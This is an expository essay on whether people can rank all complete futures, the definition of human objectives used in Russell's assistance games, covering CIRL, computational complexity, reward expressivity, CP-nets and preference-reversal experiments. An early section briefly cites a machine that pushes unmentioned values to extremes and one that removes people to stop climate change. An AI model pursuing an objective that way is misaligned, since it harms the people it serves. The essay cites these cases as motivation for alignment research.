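# Can Anyone Rank All Possible Futures? Cognitive and Computational Limits on a Definition of Human Objectives

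## Human objectives defined as a ranking of complete futures

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person but does not initially know what that person wants. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and several colleagues developed the model as a foundation for AI systems that stay under human control. The model has to define what a person wants, and it does so about as broadly as possible, as a ranking of complete futures. For any two ways the world could go from now on, the person either prefers one or likes both equally.

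The world could go in a great many ways, and nobody has compared more than a handful of them. If a human objective is a ranking of every possible future, then perhaps no human has one, and perhaps no machine could learn or use one. How serious this objection is depends on the kind of limit involved. A list of all the futures may be too long for any physical memory. A calculation may take impractically long in the worst cases but run quickly in ordinary ones. Or the task may look hopeless until someone assumes a pattern in what people care about.

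### Lotteries over complete futures

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) says almost in passing that human objectives are, "in more technical language, our preferences among lotteries over complete futures". He had already made the point more loosely in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, where he wrote that preferences extend well beyond things like pizza and prize money and "can be about entire future lives and the lives of others".

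A *future*, or trajectory, is one complete sequence of situations and actions from now to the end of the period under consideration, which might be a month or a century. A lottery is a list of possible futures with a probability for each. Russell needs lotteries because people rarely choose a future directly. They choose actions that make some futures more likely than others. A *ranking* that only puts futures in order is not enough to compare lotteries. Someone may rank three futures as good, middling and bad without having decided whether they prefer the middling one for certain or a coin toss between the other two.

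In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences among lotteries that obey a few axioms. One axiom, transitivity, says that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another, monotonicity, says that if two lotteries have only A and B as possible prizes, a person who prefers A to B prefers the lottery with the better chance of A. They proved that if a person's preferences satisfy all the axioms, there is a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average number.

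Russell once asked his graduate students what chance of a billion dollars would persuade them to give up a guaranteed ten million. They answered about 50 percent. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning the billion has a utility of 1, then ten million dollars has a utility of about 0.5, although it is only a hundredth of a billion. In principle, the same method works for futures. A future's utility is the chance of getting the best future, with the worst as the alternative, that would be just as good as getting that future for certain.

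An objective in Russell's sense therefore contains more than a ranking, because it also specifies how much better one future is than another. But anyone who has preferences among lotteries over futures also has a ranking of the futures, because a guaranteed future is a lottery with one possible outcome. Any doubt about whether people have such a ranking therefore applies to objectives in Russell's sense too.

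### Why the definition leaves nothing out

Most AI research has followed what Russell calls the standard model, in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. His case for a wider definition starts with the problem of incomplete objectives. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) describes a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables.

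This happens because the things an objective includes compete for resources with the things it omits. If an assistant's only objective is to maximize the number of hours a person works, every hour moved from sleep to work raises the score, because the objective does not count the lost sleep. The assistant therefore has no reason to stop while the person still has any sleep left to lose.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that Russell's "often" becomes "always" in a simplified world. In that world, a person cares about L attributes, and a machine maximises a continuous, strictly increasing function of only J of them, where J is smaller than L. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. In real settings, attributes do not always compete, and a chess program does no harm by ignoring its opponent's sleep. Russell accepts fixed objectives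 where people can specify everything relevant within the machine's scope of action, but he worries about machines whose scope is very wide. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) gives the extreme case of a machine that has the objective of preventing climate change and gets rid of the people who cause it.

A designer could add the missing item in each such case, but the list has no natural end, and the theorem applies again to whatever is still missing. A ranking of complete futures leaves nothing out by definition, because anything a person could want from the future is something on which two futures can differ.

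The drawback of this definition is that nobody can write the ranking down, so the machine has to start without it. Russell accounts for this in the three principles he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

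### A month with thirty decisions

Suppose a software assistant helps a person through a month that contains exactly 30 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to accept a dinner invitation on the 2nd, book the dentist, or lend the car to a brother. Suppose also that nothing else varies, so the 30 answers fix everything that happens. Each combination of answers is then one complete future, which can be written as a row of 30 letters, Y or N. There are 2³⁰ such rows, or 1,073,741,824. This simplification makes the definition easier to satisfy, since a real month has far more than 30 decisions and most of them have more than two options.

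A ranking of these futures compares any two rows, and a utility function gives every row a number. A *reward function* gives a number to each step, and the utility of the month is the sum of these numbers, possibly discounted so that later steps count for less. Researchers usually work with rewards, which means assuming that utility can be expressed as such a sum. In the book, Russell traces this assumption to a condition called stationarity, under which a person who prefers one of two futures that begin with the same event still prefers it after the event has happened. He adds that rational agents need not satisfy this condition, and that it rules out preferences that change over time.

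Adding up rewards also requires care when decisions interact. A flight booked on the 3rd and a hotel booked on the 9th may be worth a lot together but nothing apart, and no pair of separate numbers for the two bookings can capture that. The usual fix is to include in the description of the situation on the 9th that the person has a flight, so the reward for booking the hotel can depend on it.

A *policy* is a rule that says what to do in each situation, such as "accept weekend invitations unless there is an early start the next day". A machine's *belief* is its probability distribution over whatever it cannot observe, which here is the person's preferences.

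### How an assistance game runs

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model of the same name, often shortened to CIRL. Its players are a human H and a robot R, which may be any machine. They share a reward function, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the current state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the players' actions, and θ represents what the human wants.

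θ can represent almost anything. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AssistanceZero* that for a programming assistant it might be the set of tests that the finished code should pass. In their Minecraft experiments, θ is the structure the human intends to build. Correctly placing or removing a block earns a reward of 1 and doing so incorrectly earns −1, so the undiscounted total measures how much closer the human and the assistant have come to the intended structure.

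Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a version in which the players take turns:

1. Chance picks a starting state and a value of θ. The human observes θ and the robot does not. Both know the prior, meaning the probabilities with which chance picks.
2. The human acts, and the robot sees the action.
3. The robot updates its belief about θ.
4. The robot acts in the light of the new belief.
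5. The world moves to its next state, both players receive the same reward, and play returns to step 2.

In the 2016 version, both players choose at each step and see each other's choice afterwards. In both versions, the aim is to find a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. For each candidate θ, the robot multiplies the candidate's previous probability by the probability that a person with that θ would have acted as this person did, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the assistant in the thirty-decision month considers two candidates, a person who wants company and a person who wants rest, and gives each a probability of one half. It assumes that the first accepts a dinner invitation 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent. If the person accepts, the probability of "wants company"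 rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8. A second acceptance would raise it to about 0.94, whereas a refusal would return it to 0.5. These results depend on the assumed 80 and 20 percent, so an assistant with wrong assumptions about how people act will arrive at the wrong belief even if its arithmetic is correct.

Because the human also knows that the robot is learning, the human can benefit from acting as a teacher. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items in total. The robot then makes either fifty of each or ninety of one kind.

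Let θ be 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. A person working alone should make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. Suppose a robot then joins, starting with every value of θ equally likely and assuming that people act as if no robot were there. If the person makes two paperclips, the robot infers that θ is between 0.5 and 1 and makes ninety more, worth 46.8 to the person. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes fifty of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.04 from their own work and gains 3.2 from the robot's. So a robot that assumes behaviour directly shows preference will sometimes misread people who act sensibly around it.

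Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that an optimal pair of policies needs no information about the past beyond what the current state and the robot's belief contain. This lets them recast the two-player game as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker plans step by step while part of the situation, here θ, stays hidden. The recast problem is easier than the original appears, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still call exact solutions intractable in general.

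### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists sort problems by how fast the work grows as the problem grows. A problem is *tractable* if some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows as a polynomial in the length of the problem's description, such as n² or n³ for a description of length n. The work of checking all the rows of the month grows exponentially, because each further decision doubles it. A computer that checks a billion rows per second finishes the thirty-decision month in about a second. It needs more than 36 years for sixty decisions and about 39 billion years for ninety.

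Sometimes there is a shortcut. Suppose each yes costs some money and brings some benefit, and the benefits add up. The person wants a total benefit above some target without going over a budget. Checking whether a proposed row meets both conditions takes two sums. Finding a row that does is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found a tractable method for any NP-hard problem or proved that no such method exists. But if all prices are whole dollars and the budget is 2,000 dollars, a textbook method solves the thirty-decision case in about 60,000 steps. The problem is hard only when the prices have very many digits.

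*PSPACE-complete* problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Many involve planning against events outside one's control. An example is deciding whether some choice today guarantees that, whatever happens tomorrow, there will be a good choice the day after, and so on to the end of the month. A plan for this has to cover every possible sequence of events, so even checking the plan may take a very long time. For these problems too, no one has found a tractable method or proved that none exists.

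A proof rules out any polynomial-time algorithm for *NEXP-complete* problems, the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that planning for a team whose members each see different things is NEXP-complete in general. Assistance games avoid the worst of this difficulty because the only private information is the human's knowledge of θ.

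All three labels describe how hard the worst cases become as problems grow. They don't apply to a single month with thirty decisions, and they don't imply that a typical case is hard. They also depend on how the problem is written down. If the input is a table with a utility for each of the billion rows, finding the best row counts as tractable, because it takes only one pass through the table and tractability is measured relative to the length of the input. A large number of possibilities also doesn't prove that a problem is unmanageable. Russell points out that older planning algorithms typically handled up to a million states, while reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, has coped satisfactorily with Go and its 10¹⁷⁰ positions. This doesn't mean that it plays Go perfectly.

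The objection to Russell's definition therefore divides into three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is whether a person can have a ranking of complete futures, since the basic assistance game assumes that the human knows θ. The second is whether, if so, a machine can learn that ranking from what the person says and does. The third is whether a machine that has learned all or part of the ranking can work out how to act on it.

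## How much information a ranking contains and how it can be compressed

The most literal way to have a ranking is to list every future from best to worst. For the thirty-decision month, this list has N = 2³⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion. The objection to Russell's definition relies heavily on the length of such lists, but there are other ways to have a ranking.

### The size of the list

Two decisions produce four futures. Any of the four can come first, any of the other three second, and either of the remaining two third, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible rankings without ties. In the same way, N futures have N! possible rankings, where N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N.

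A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so k bits can distinguish at most 2ᵏ possibilities. Singling out one of N! rankings therefore takes log₂(N!) bits, which for large N is close to N × (log₂N − 1.44). For the month, that is about 28.6 bits for each future and 3.1 × 10¹⁰ bits in total, or 3.8 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Allowing ties adds about 2 percent.

A person who makes ten small decisions a day makes 300 in a month, and a ranking of the resulting futures takes about 6 × 10⁹² bits. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Seth Lloyd (2002) used the laws of physics to estimate that the universe can hold about 10⁹⁰ bits in matter, or about 10¹²⁰ if gravitation counts too. The ranking is about 600 times too large for the first figure but fits within the second. With 400 decisions, it needs about 10¹²³ bits, which exceeds both figures, so better hardware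 could not store it.

A cleverer way of writing the list down would not help either, at least for most rankings. There are about 2 to the power of 8 million different files of up to one megabyte, and each file can describe at most one ranking. But the thirty-decision month has about 2 to the power of 31 billion rankings, so less than one in 2 to the power of 30 billion of them fits into a megabyte. Fewer than one ranking in a hundred million can be shortened by even 30 of its 31 billion bits. This argument only counts descriptions, so it holds for every possible language and compression program.

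### Rankings that follow from a short rule

The counting argument is about a ranking drawn at random from all possible rankings, which has no pattern. Such a ranking might put a month with a dentist appointment near the top and the same month without the appointment near the bottom, then reverse the two if the person also lends out the car. Nobody could store human preferences if they were like this, but the argument doesn't establish whether they are. A ranking with a pattern can have a very short description.

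Whole numbers are a familiar example. There are far more 300-digit numbers than there are futures in a month with 300 decisions, and nobody has a list of them in order of size. But anyone can tell which of two such numbers is larger by comparing the first digit where they differ. This one-sentence rule settles every comparison without a list.

A rule can also cover lotteries. Russell imagines a cyclist with no brakes who can hit one wall at ten miles per hour or another at twenty. He assumes that the cyclist prefers less severe injuries and that, for any level of injury, a faster collision is more likely to exceed it. It follows that hitting the first wall has the higher expected utility, so nobody has to assign a number to any injury or probability to compare the two options.

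The simplest rule for the month gives each decision a weight, which is how much better a yes is than a no. Dinner on the 2nd might have a weight of 3, the dentist 2, and lending the car −4. The utility of a month is the sum of the weights of its yeses, so thirty weights rank all 1.07 billion futures. Stored as 64-bit numbers, the weights take up 240 bytes, about a sixteen-millionth of the space the list needs.

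| Decisions | Futures | Bits to single out one ranking | Weights in an additive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 8,770 | 10 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1.9 × 10⁷ | 20 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 30 |
| 300 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 6 × 10⁹² | 300 |

The compression comes from ruling out nearly all rankings in advance. If dinner makes one month better, it has to make every month better by the same amount. Only 8 of the 24 strict rankings satisfy this requirement with two decisions, and only 96 of the 40,320 satisfy it with three.

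Some of the excluded rankings are sensible, such as one that values the flight and the hotel only together. The rule can represent this preference if it also includes a number for each pair of decisions, equal to the extra value of saying yes to both. Thirty decisions form 435 pairs, so the rule now takes 465 numbers, still less than 4 kilobytes. Groups of three would add another 4,060 numbers. If every group of every size gets its own number, the total is 2³⁰ − 1, and the rule is as long as a table with one entry for each future.

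How far a person's ranking can be compressed therefore depends on how many of their decisions interact and how large the interacting groups are. Learning this requires studying people, because it can't be derived from the number of possible futures.

### The assumption behind adding up rewards

Researchers use reward functions for futures of arbitrary length, because weights for a fixed set of decisions don't help there. Reward functions need an assumption about time called stationarity, which the economist Tjalling Koopmans studied in *Stationary ordinal utility and impatience* (1960). In Russell's version, if two futures begin with the same event, a preference between them stays the same after that event happens.

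It is not obvious why this should turn utility into a sum. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, prove a closely related result. The hypothesis in their title, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. One condition they consider comes from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, and its name is Memoryless. It requires that a person who prefers lottery A to lottery B also prefers "step t, then A" to "step t, then B", and the other way round, whatever step t is. The argument then runs as follows:

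1. Let u(h) be the utility of a sequence of steps h, with the empty sequence worth 0. Let v(h) be the utility of the longer sequence "t, then h". By the Memoryless condition, u and v lead to the same choice between any two lotteries.
2. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem fixes a utility function except for its zero point and its unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures. So v(h) must equal r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r(t) and γ(t) are two numbers that depend only on t.
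3. The same reasoning applies to the first step of h, then to the next, and so on. A future with three steps has the utility r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃).

Here r(t) is the reward for a step, and γ(t) is the discount on everything after it. Each possible kind of step needs only two numbers, however long the futures are. Compressing the ranking this much requires a strong assumption. Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds these numbers by comparing sequences of at most two steps and lotteries over them. Its running time depends on the number of kinds of step, not on the length of a future.

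γ can differ from step to step and can even exceed 1, which would make later steps count for more, so the result is not yet the familiar sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues replace Memoryless with a stricter axiom that keeps γ between 0 and 1. A plain sum with no discount requires a person's preferences to satisfy a further axiom, additivity. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that without additivity, each step may need a multiplier as well as a reward.

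Russell's caveat that rational agents need not satisfy stationarity applies to all these conditions. They also fail in ordinary cases. Bowling and colleagues mention a person who would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days but, once the 100 days have passed, would rather take the $100 than wait another day for the $110. The preference reverses even though both futures begin with the same 100 days.

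### Preferences that no sum of rewards can express

A person can also have stable, ordinary preferences that a sum of rewards can't represent. Suppose a man grew up in Lisbon and his wife in Oslo. He wants to spend half of his life in each city, in either order, and would be less happy spending all of it in one. Let L₁ and O₁ be the rewards for living in Lisbon and Oslo during the first half of his life, and L₂ and O₂ the rewards for the second half.

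He prefers Lisbon followed by Oslo to Lisbon throughout, so L₁ + O₂ must be greater than L₁ + L₂, and therefore O₂ > L₂. He also prefers Oslo followed by Lisbon to Oslo throughout, so O₁ + L₂ must be greater than O₁ + O₂, and therefore L₂ > O₂. No four numbers can satisfy both conditions. Discounting the second half doesn't help, because it shrinks L₂ and O₂ without changing which is larger.

As with the flight and the hotel, the remedy is to add memory to the description of the situation. If the description in the second half of his life includes where he lived before, Oslo can have a high reward after Lisbon and a low one after Oslo. This requires two extra numbers. If he instead cares about spending equal numbers of years in each city over thirty years, the description needs a running count of the years in Lisbon, which has 31 possible values, but not a record of which years they were.

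As Bowling and colleagues note, anyone with a utility function over sequences of every length can in principle turn it into rewards by defining the reward for each step as the amount by which that step changes the utility of the sequence so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole future. But they save space only when a short summary of the past is enough to determine each reward. In the general case, each reward depends on everything that has happened. A decision in the thirty-decision month can arise in 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁹ = 2³⁰ − 1 different situations, so the reward table is as unwieldy as the list it was meant to replace.

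In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied rewards without added memory, which depend only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state. They considered a designer who uses such a reward to convey a task to a learning agent. The task could be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories. They proved that some tasks of each type, in some environments, cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. Their example for trajectories has two states and two actions, and the designer wants the agent to take each action once. This is the same pattern as spending half of a life in Lisbon and the other half in Oslo. They also showed that changing the discount factor or how actions lead from state to state does not make the example expressible.

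Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that may move in any direction but must always move in the same one. The robot's state is its position. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a simple explanation of why no Markov reward can express this task. For any Markov reward, each state has a set of best actions, and a policy is optimal exactly when it always picks from those sets. If "always left" and "always up" are both optimal, then left and up are both among the best actions everywhere, so a robot that zigzags between them is also optimal. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

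Not all of these failures affect Russell's definition. In one of Abel and colleagues' examples, Alice accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. Bowling and colleagues observe that the two policies produce the same outcomes, so someone whose preferences concern only outcomes has no reason to distinguish them. The example with one action of each kind is more serious because the futures themselves differ, and it violates Bowling and colleagues' axiom about time.

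Abel and colleagues also looked for such failures in randomly generated tasks. They generated small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly all settings, some sets had no Markov reward. The share of sets that had one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. These results provide little evidence about how often human preferences have this problem, but they show that it also occurs in tasks that weren't designed to produce it.

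When a suitable reward exists, a computer can find it in polynomial time. Each comparison between two trajectories becomes a linear inequality with the rewards as unknowns, and linear programming, a standard method, either solves the inequalities or shows that they have no solution. This is less useful for complete rankings because the input is the ordering itself. In the month example, Alice would first have to supply the ordered list of a billion futures. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so Alice has to know where Bob will operate.

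Other preferences fail before rewards are considered. Suppose someone wants as much enjoyment as possible, provided that they do not overspend on average. In month A they get 1 unit of enjoyment and break even, and in month B they get 2 units but overspend by $100. They choose A. In a third month, C, they get no enjoyment and save $100. They are then offered a coin toss between A and C or one between B and C. The second toss breaks even on average and has an expected enjoyment of 1, against 0.5 for the first, so they choose the toss that includes B.

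This reversal violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which says that mixing the same chance of C into both options must not change the preference between them. Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this kind, which maximise one quantity while limiting the average of another, can violate both independence and a second axiom, continuity. No utility function over futures represents such a goal, so it falls outside Russell's definition, and using a more flexible reward function would not change that.

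The axioms also require a person to prefer one option in every pair or judge the two equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from this that anyone who expresses all goals as rewards has to deny that two goals can ever be incomparable.

### Compact descriptions that are slow to use

One format requires less and leaves some pairs of futures unranked. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) describes a way to store conditional preferences as a network. Each rule in a CP-net compares two answers to one decision, given the answers to certain other decisions and with everything else equal. For example, a rule might be "if I go out to dinner, I would rather book a taxi than not". If each preference in the thirty-decision month depends on at most three other decisions, the network needs at most 30 × 8 = 240 rules.

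These rules can capture some patterns that a sum cannot. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a diner who prefers red wine if the food is meat and white if it is fish, and who prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white. The diner therefore prefers both matching dinners to both mismatched ones. Separate rewards for wine and food cannot express this, for the same reason as in the case of the two cities. The rules do not determine which matching dinner is better.

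Comparing futures that differ in several decisions requires chaining rules together. Suppose a person prefers going out to dinner to staying in, whatever else happens, and wants a taxi when going out but not when staying in. No single rule compares dinner without a taxi to staying in with a taxi waiting outside. But cancelling the taxi improves the evening at home, and going out to dinner then improves it again, so dinner without a taxi is better. A change to one answer is an *improving flip* if a rule supports the change. One future dominates another if a chain of improving flips leads from the second to the first.

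Here the chain has two flips and is easy to find. With more decisions and rules, a chain may have to change the same answer many times, since a flip that is an improvement now can stop being one after other answers change. Chains can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Goldsmith and colleagues proved that deciding whether one future dominates another is PSPACE-complete for CP-nets in general, even if every decision has only two possible answers. They did this by translating a classic planning problem, finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given state to a goal, into a CP-net in which improving flips replace the actions. A fast method for comparing futures would therefore also be a fast method for planning.

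Checking whether the rules are consistent, meaning that no chain of improvements leads from a future back to itself, is just as hard. The rules are guaranteed to be consistent if the dependencies between decisions never form a circle, unlike those between the wine and the food. Comparisons can also be easier under this restriction, and they become tractable with some additional assumptions. But Goldsmith and colleagues cite a result that, for decisions with two answers, only an exponentially small share of all rankings is compatible with at least one circle-free CP-net.

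How hard a compact description is to use also depends on the question. According to *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009), finding the best future in a circle-free CP-net takes only linear time, while comparing two given futures can be NP-hard. To find the best future, a program starts with the decisions that depend on no others, picks the preferred answers, and then uses those to settle the remaining decisions. With additive weights, comparison can be the easier task. Comparing two months takes a few dozen additions, but finding the best month within a budget means solving the NP-hard problem described earlier.

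The thirty-decision month is still small enough for brute force. Each of its 1.07 billion futures differs from thirty others by a single answer, so a computer can search all the possible flips for a chain. With 300 decisions, both storing the list and searching exhaustively are impossible. A program then has to exploit how the decisions depend on one another, and for some networks no known method does this quickly.

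## Whether a person can have such a ranking

Saying that a person has a ranking of futures can mean at least three things. It can mean that the person's brain stores the ranking, as it stores a phone number. It can mean that the person can work out any comparison when it comes up, as many people can multiply 37 by 48 without having memorised the answer. Or it can mean only that the person would answer consistently if shown any two futures, however they reached their answers. Most of the objections concern storage and calculation, while Russell defends little more than consistent answers, so a good argument on one side often doesn't address the other side's claim.

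### Storing a ranking or working it out

Nobody could memorise the ranking as a list. Even for the thirty-decision month, looking at each future for one second would take 34 years. A person could remember a short rule, but would have to apply it to settle any comparison, so the question is whether people can do the calculation.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon (1955) doubted that people can rank all possible outcomes. According to Simon, textbook theory requires a person to know exactly what might follow from each action, attach a value to every possible outcome, and rank them all. If the outcomes are uncertain, the person may also need their probabilities. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people do or could perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He relied on introspection and everyday observation, and conceded that the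 unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious. His paper therefore removes the presumption that people have such a procedure, without proving that they lack one.

Simon's account of choice needs far less than a ranking of all possible futures. Someone selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer above that price. If no offer is high enough, the seller lowers the price. Finding the asking price with the highest expected proceeds would take nearly complete information about the probabilities of offers on all later days, which the seller doesn't have. Simon also tried this kind of search on two chess positions. He estimated that eight moves by each player can unfold in about 10²⁴ ways. By looking for a good move rather than the best one, he cut the lines he examined to fewer than 100.

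Another passage in the paper raises a more serious problem for Russell's definition. A person may compare two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige, which have no common unit. Simon's central argument is that people do not in general have weights for combining such things. A faster brain would not help someone who lacks the weights. The additive rule for the month assigned 3 to dinner on the 2nd and 2 to the dentist, but if nothing about the person fixes these numbers, the rule has no values to add.

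Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of choice under uncertainty, accepted that his theory applies only where people can plan for everything in advance. His axioms, published in 1954, concern actions whose results depend on unknown facts, and they yield both probabilities and utilities. His book, *Foundations of Statistics*, follows the proverb "look before you leap", which he contrasted with "cross that bridge when you come to it". *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one in which it is always feasible to look before leaping. In a large world, people cannot make some decisions until the situation arises.

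Savage thought his theory was valid only in small worlds. According to *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017), he called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply it anywhere else. *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (Savage, 2020), by his son, quotes him as writing that it is "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" in this way. In the father's own book, "ridiculous" describes the idea of choosing now one detailed policy for the rest of one's life. A person who could compare any two lotteries over complete futures could do nearly that.

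Savage's complaint is mainly about planning, though. Choosing a policy for life means surveying every policy and everything that might happen under each. Comparing two futures that someone else has fully described is a smaller task. The limit he describes therefore applies more strongly to Russell's lotteries than to guaranteed futures.

In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, Iris van Rooij (2008) turned such worries into a constraint on theories of the mind. People have limited time and memory, so a theory cannot be right if it implies that they can solve an intractable problem in general. A common version of the thesis allows only capacities that a computer could reproduce in polynomial time. Van Rooij considers this too strict and also allows the time to grow exponentially with some feature of the problem, provided that this feature stays small in the situations people face.

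In the month example, this feature could be the number of other answers that affect the value of each answer. If that number is 3, each decision needs a table of 16 numbers, and comparing two months means looking up one number in each table for each month. A mind could do this even for long futures. If the value of each answer depends on all the others, each table has as many entries as there are futures, and no mind could work with it.

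The thesis therefore excludes a mind that can settle every comparison in an arbitrary CP-net, because those comparisons are PSPACE-complete in general, but it permits rankings based on additive weights. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites van Rooij among others for the claim that many decision problems are intractable to solve optimally, which makes optimal choice an implausible model of human behaviour. This is convincing for finding the best option, but comparing two options can be much easier.

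### What mistakes reveal about preferences

Russell agrees that people cannot behave as the theory of rational choice prescribes. He attributes a good deal of human cognition to the mismatch between "our small, slow brains" and the decisions people face. But he argues that people can choose the rational action without calculating expected utilities. If someone tries to poke their own eye, the eyelid closes, which is rational although nobody has calculated anything. He calls maximising expected utility "a purely external description of a rational entity".

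Treating the ranking as an external description means that it need not be stored anywhere, but this may not answer the other objections. The description fits only if a person's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. A reflex can meet this condition for one familiar danger because evolution has had a very long time to tune it, but nobody has had such training in choosing between two possible lives. Russell also accepts the experimental evidence that people systematically violate the axioms, and he declines to defend utility theory as a model of human behaviour. An external description of what people do would then not be a consistent ranking.

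He needs a further argument, which he takes from chess. Even on a small board with exact rules, people can't find the right moves because the problem is too complex, not because their preferences are irrational, so losing a game doesn't show that a player wanted to lose.

*How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (Carsten Murawski and Peter Bossaerts, 2016) reports an experiment that isolates the same kind of failure. Volunteers tried to solve the knapsack problem, in which each item has a value and a weight, and the goal is to choose the most valuable combination that stays under a weight limit. Their task was a small version of the NP-hard problem about the month with a budget. With twelve items there are only 4,096 combinations, and a person can compare any two by adding up their values. Only a minority of the participants found the best combination, and those who did appeared not to realise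 it. Participants also did worse on problems that were harder by a computer scientist's measure.

The experimenters supplied the volunteers with a complete ranking of the combinations, but the volunteers still failed to choose the highest-ranked one. A person's failure to choose the best future is therefore no evidence that they have no ranking.

Chess and the knapsack experiment show that a ranking can exist even when people choose badly. But the rules of chess put a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, and the experiment displayed the values on the screen. Nobody supplies the values of a life, so these cases cannot show that a person has a ranking of possible futures. Simon's worry about missing weights applies to this case, where no ranking has been written down.

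Russell distinguishes several reasons why people hesitate. He doesn't know whether he would like durian, a fruit that some people compare to the finest flavours and others to sewage, because he has never eaten it. He can't say which of two positions in the game of Go he prefers because he can't work out where each would lead. A school leaver offered "librarian" or "coal miner" by a careers adviser has barely heard a description of either. She is comparing two probability distributions over complete futures, assuming she makes the best of whichever career she picks.

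In all these cases, a person can hesitate and still have preferences. Russell concludes that simple choices provide only indirect evidence of what people want, so he defines preferences over complete futures, which have no unknown consequences left to work out. This definition removes the Go player's problem, but the person now has to evaluate something enormous.

### Answers that change with the question

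If the ranking consists of the answers people would give, those answers have to stay the same when someone asks for them in a different way. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a case in which they do not, and reported it in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They used pairs of bets like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance of losing | Loss | Average result |
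|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | 1% | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | 67% | $2 | $3.94 |

In the first of three experiments, students chose whether they would rather play the safe bet or the long shot in each of several pairs. Later they put a price on each bet separately. Of the 173 students, 127 asked for more money for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet over it.

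Suppose such a person prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. They are indifferent between the long shot and $6, prefer $6 to $4, and are indifferent between $4 and the safe bet. They should therefore prefer the long shot, yet they chose the safe bet. No ranking of the bets and the sums of money is compatible with all of these answers.

The result has held up well. Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino who were playing with their own money. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then set out to discredit it. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they paid participants according to their decisions and checked several alternative explanations, but the reversals remained.

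A common explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the size of the prize, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one, rather than recall one they already had. If they are right, asking about the same pair of futures in different ways can produce different preferences.

Russell could reply that his definition uses only choices, so the prices don't count. That would restore consistency in this experiment, but the ranking would then depend partly on how people are asked. He would also need to explain why choosing reveals what people want better than pricing does.

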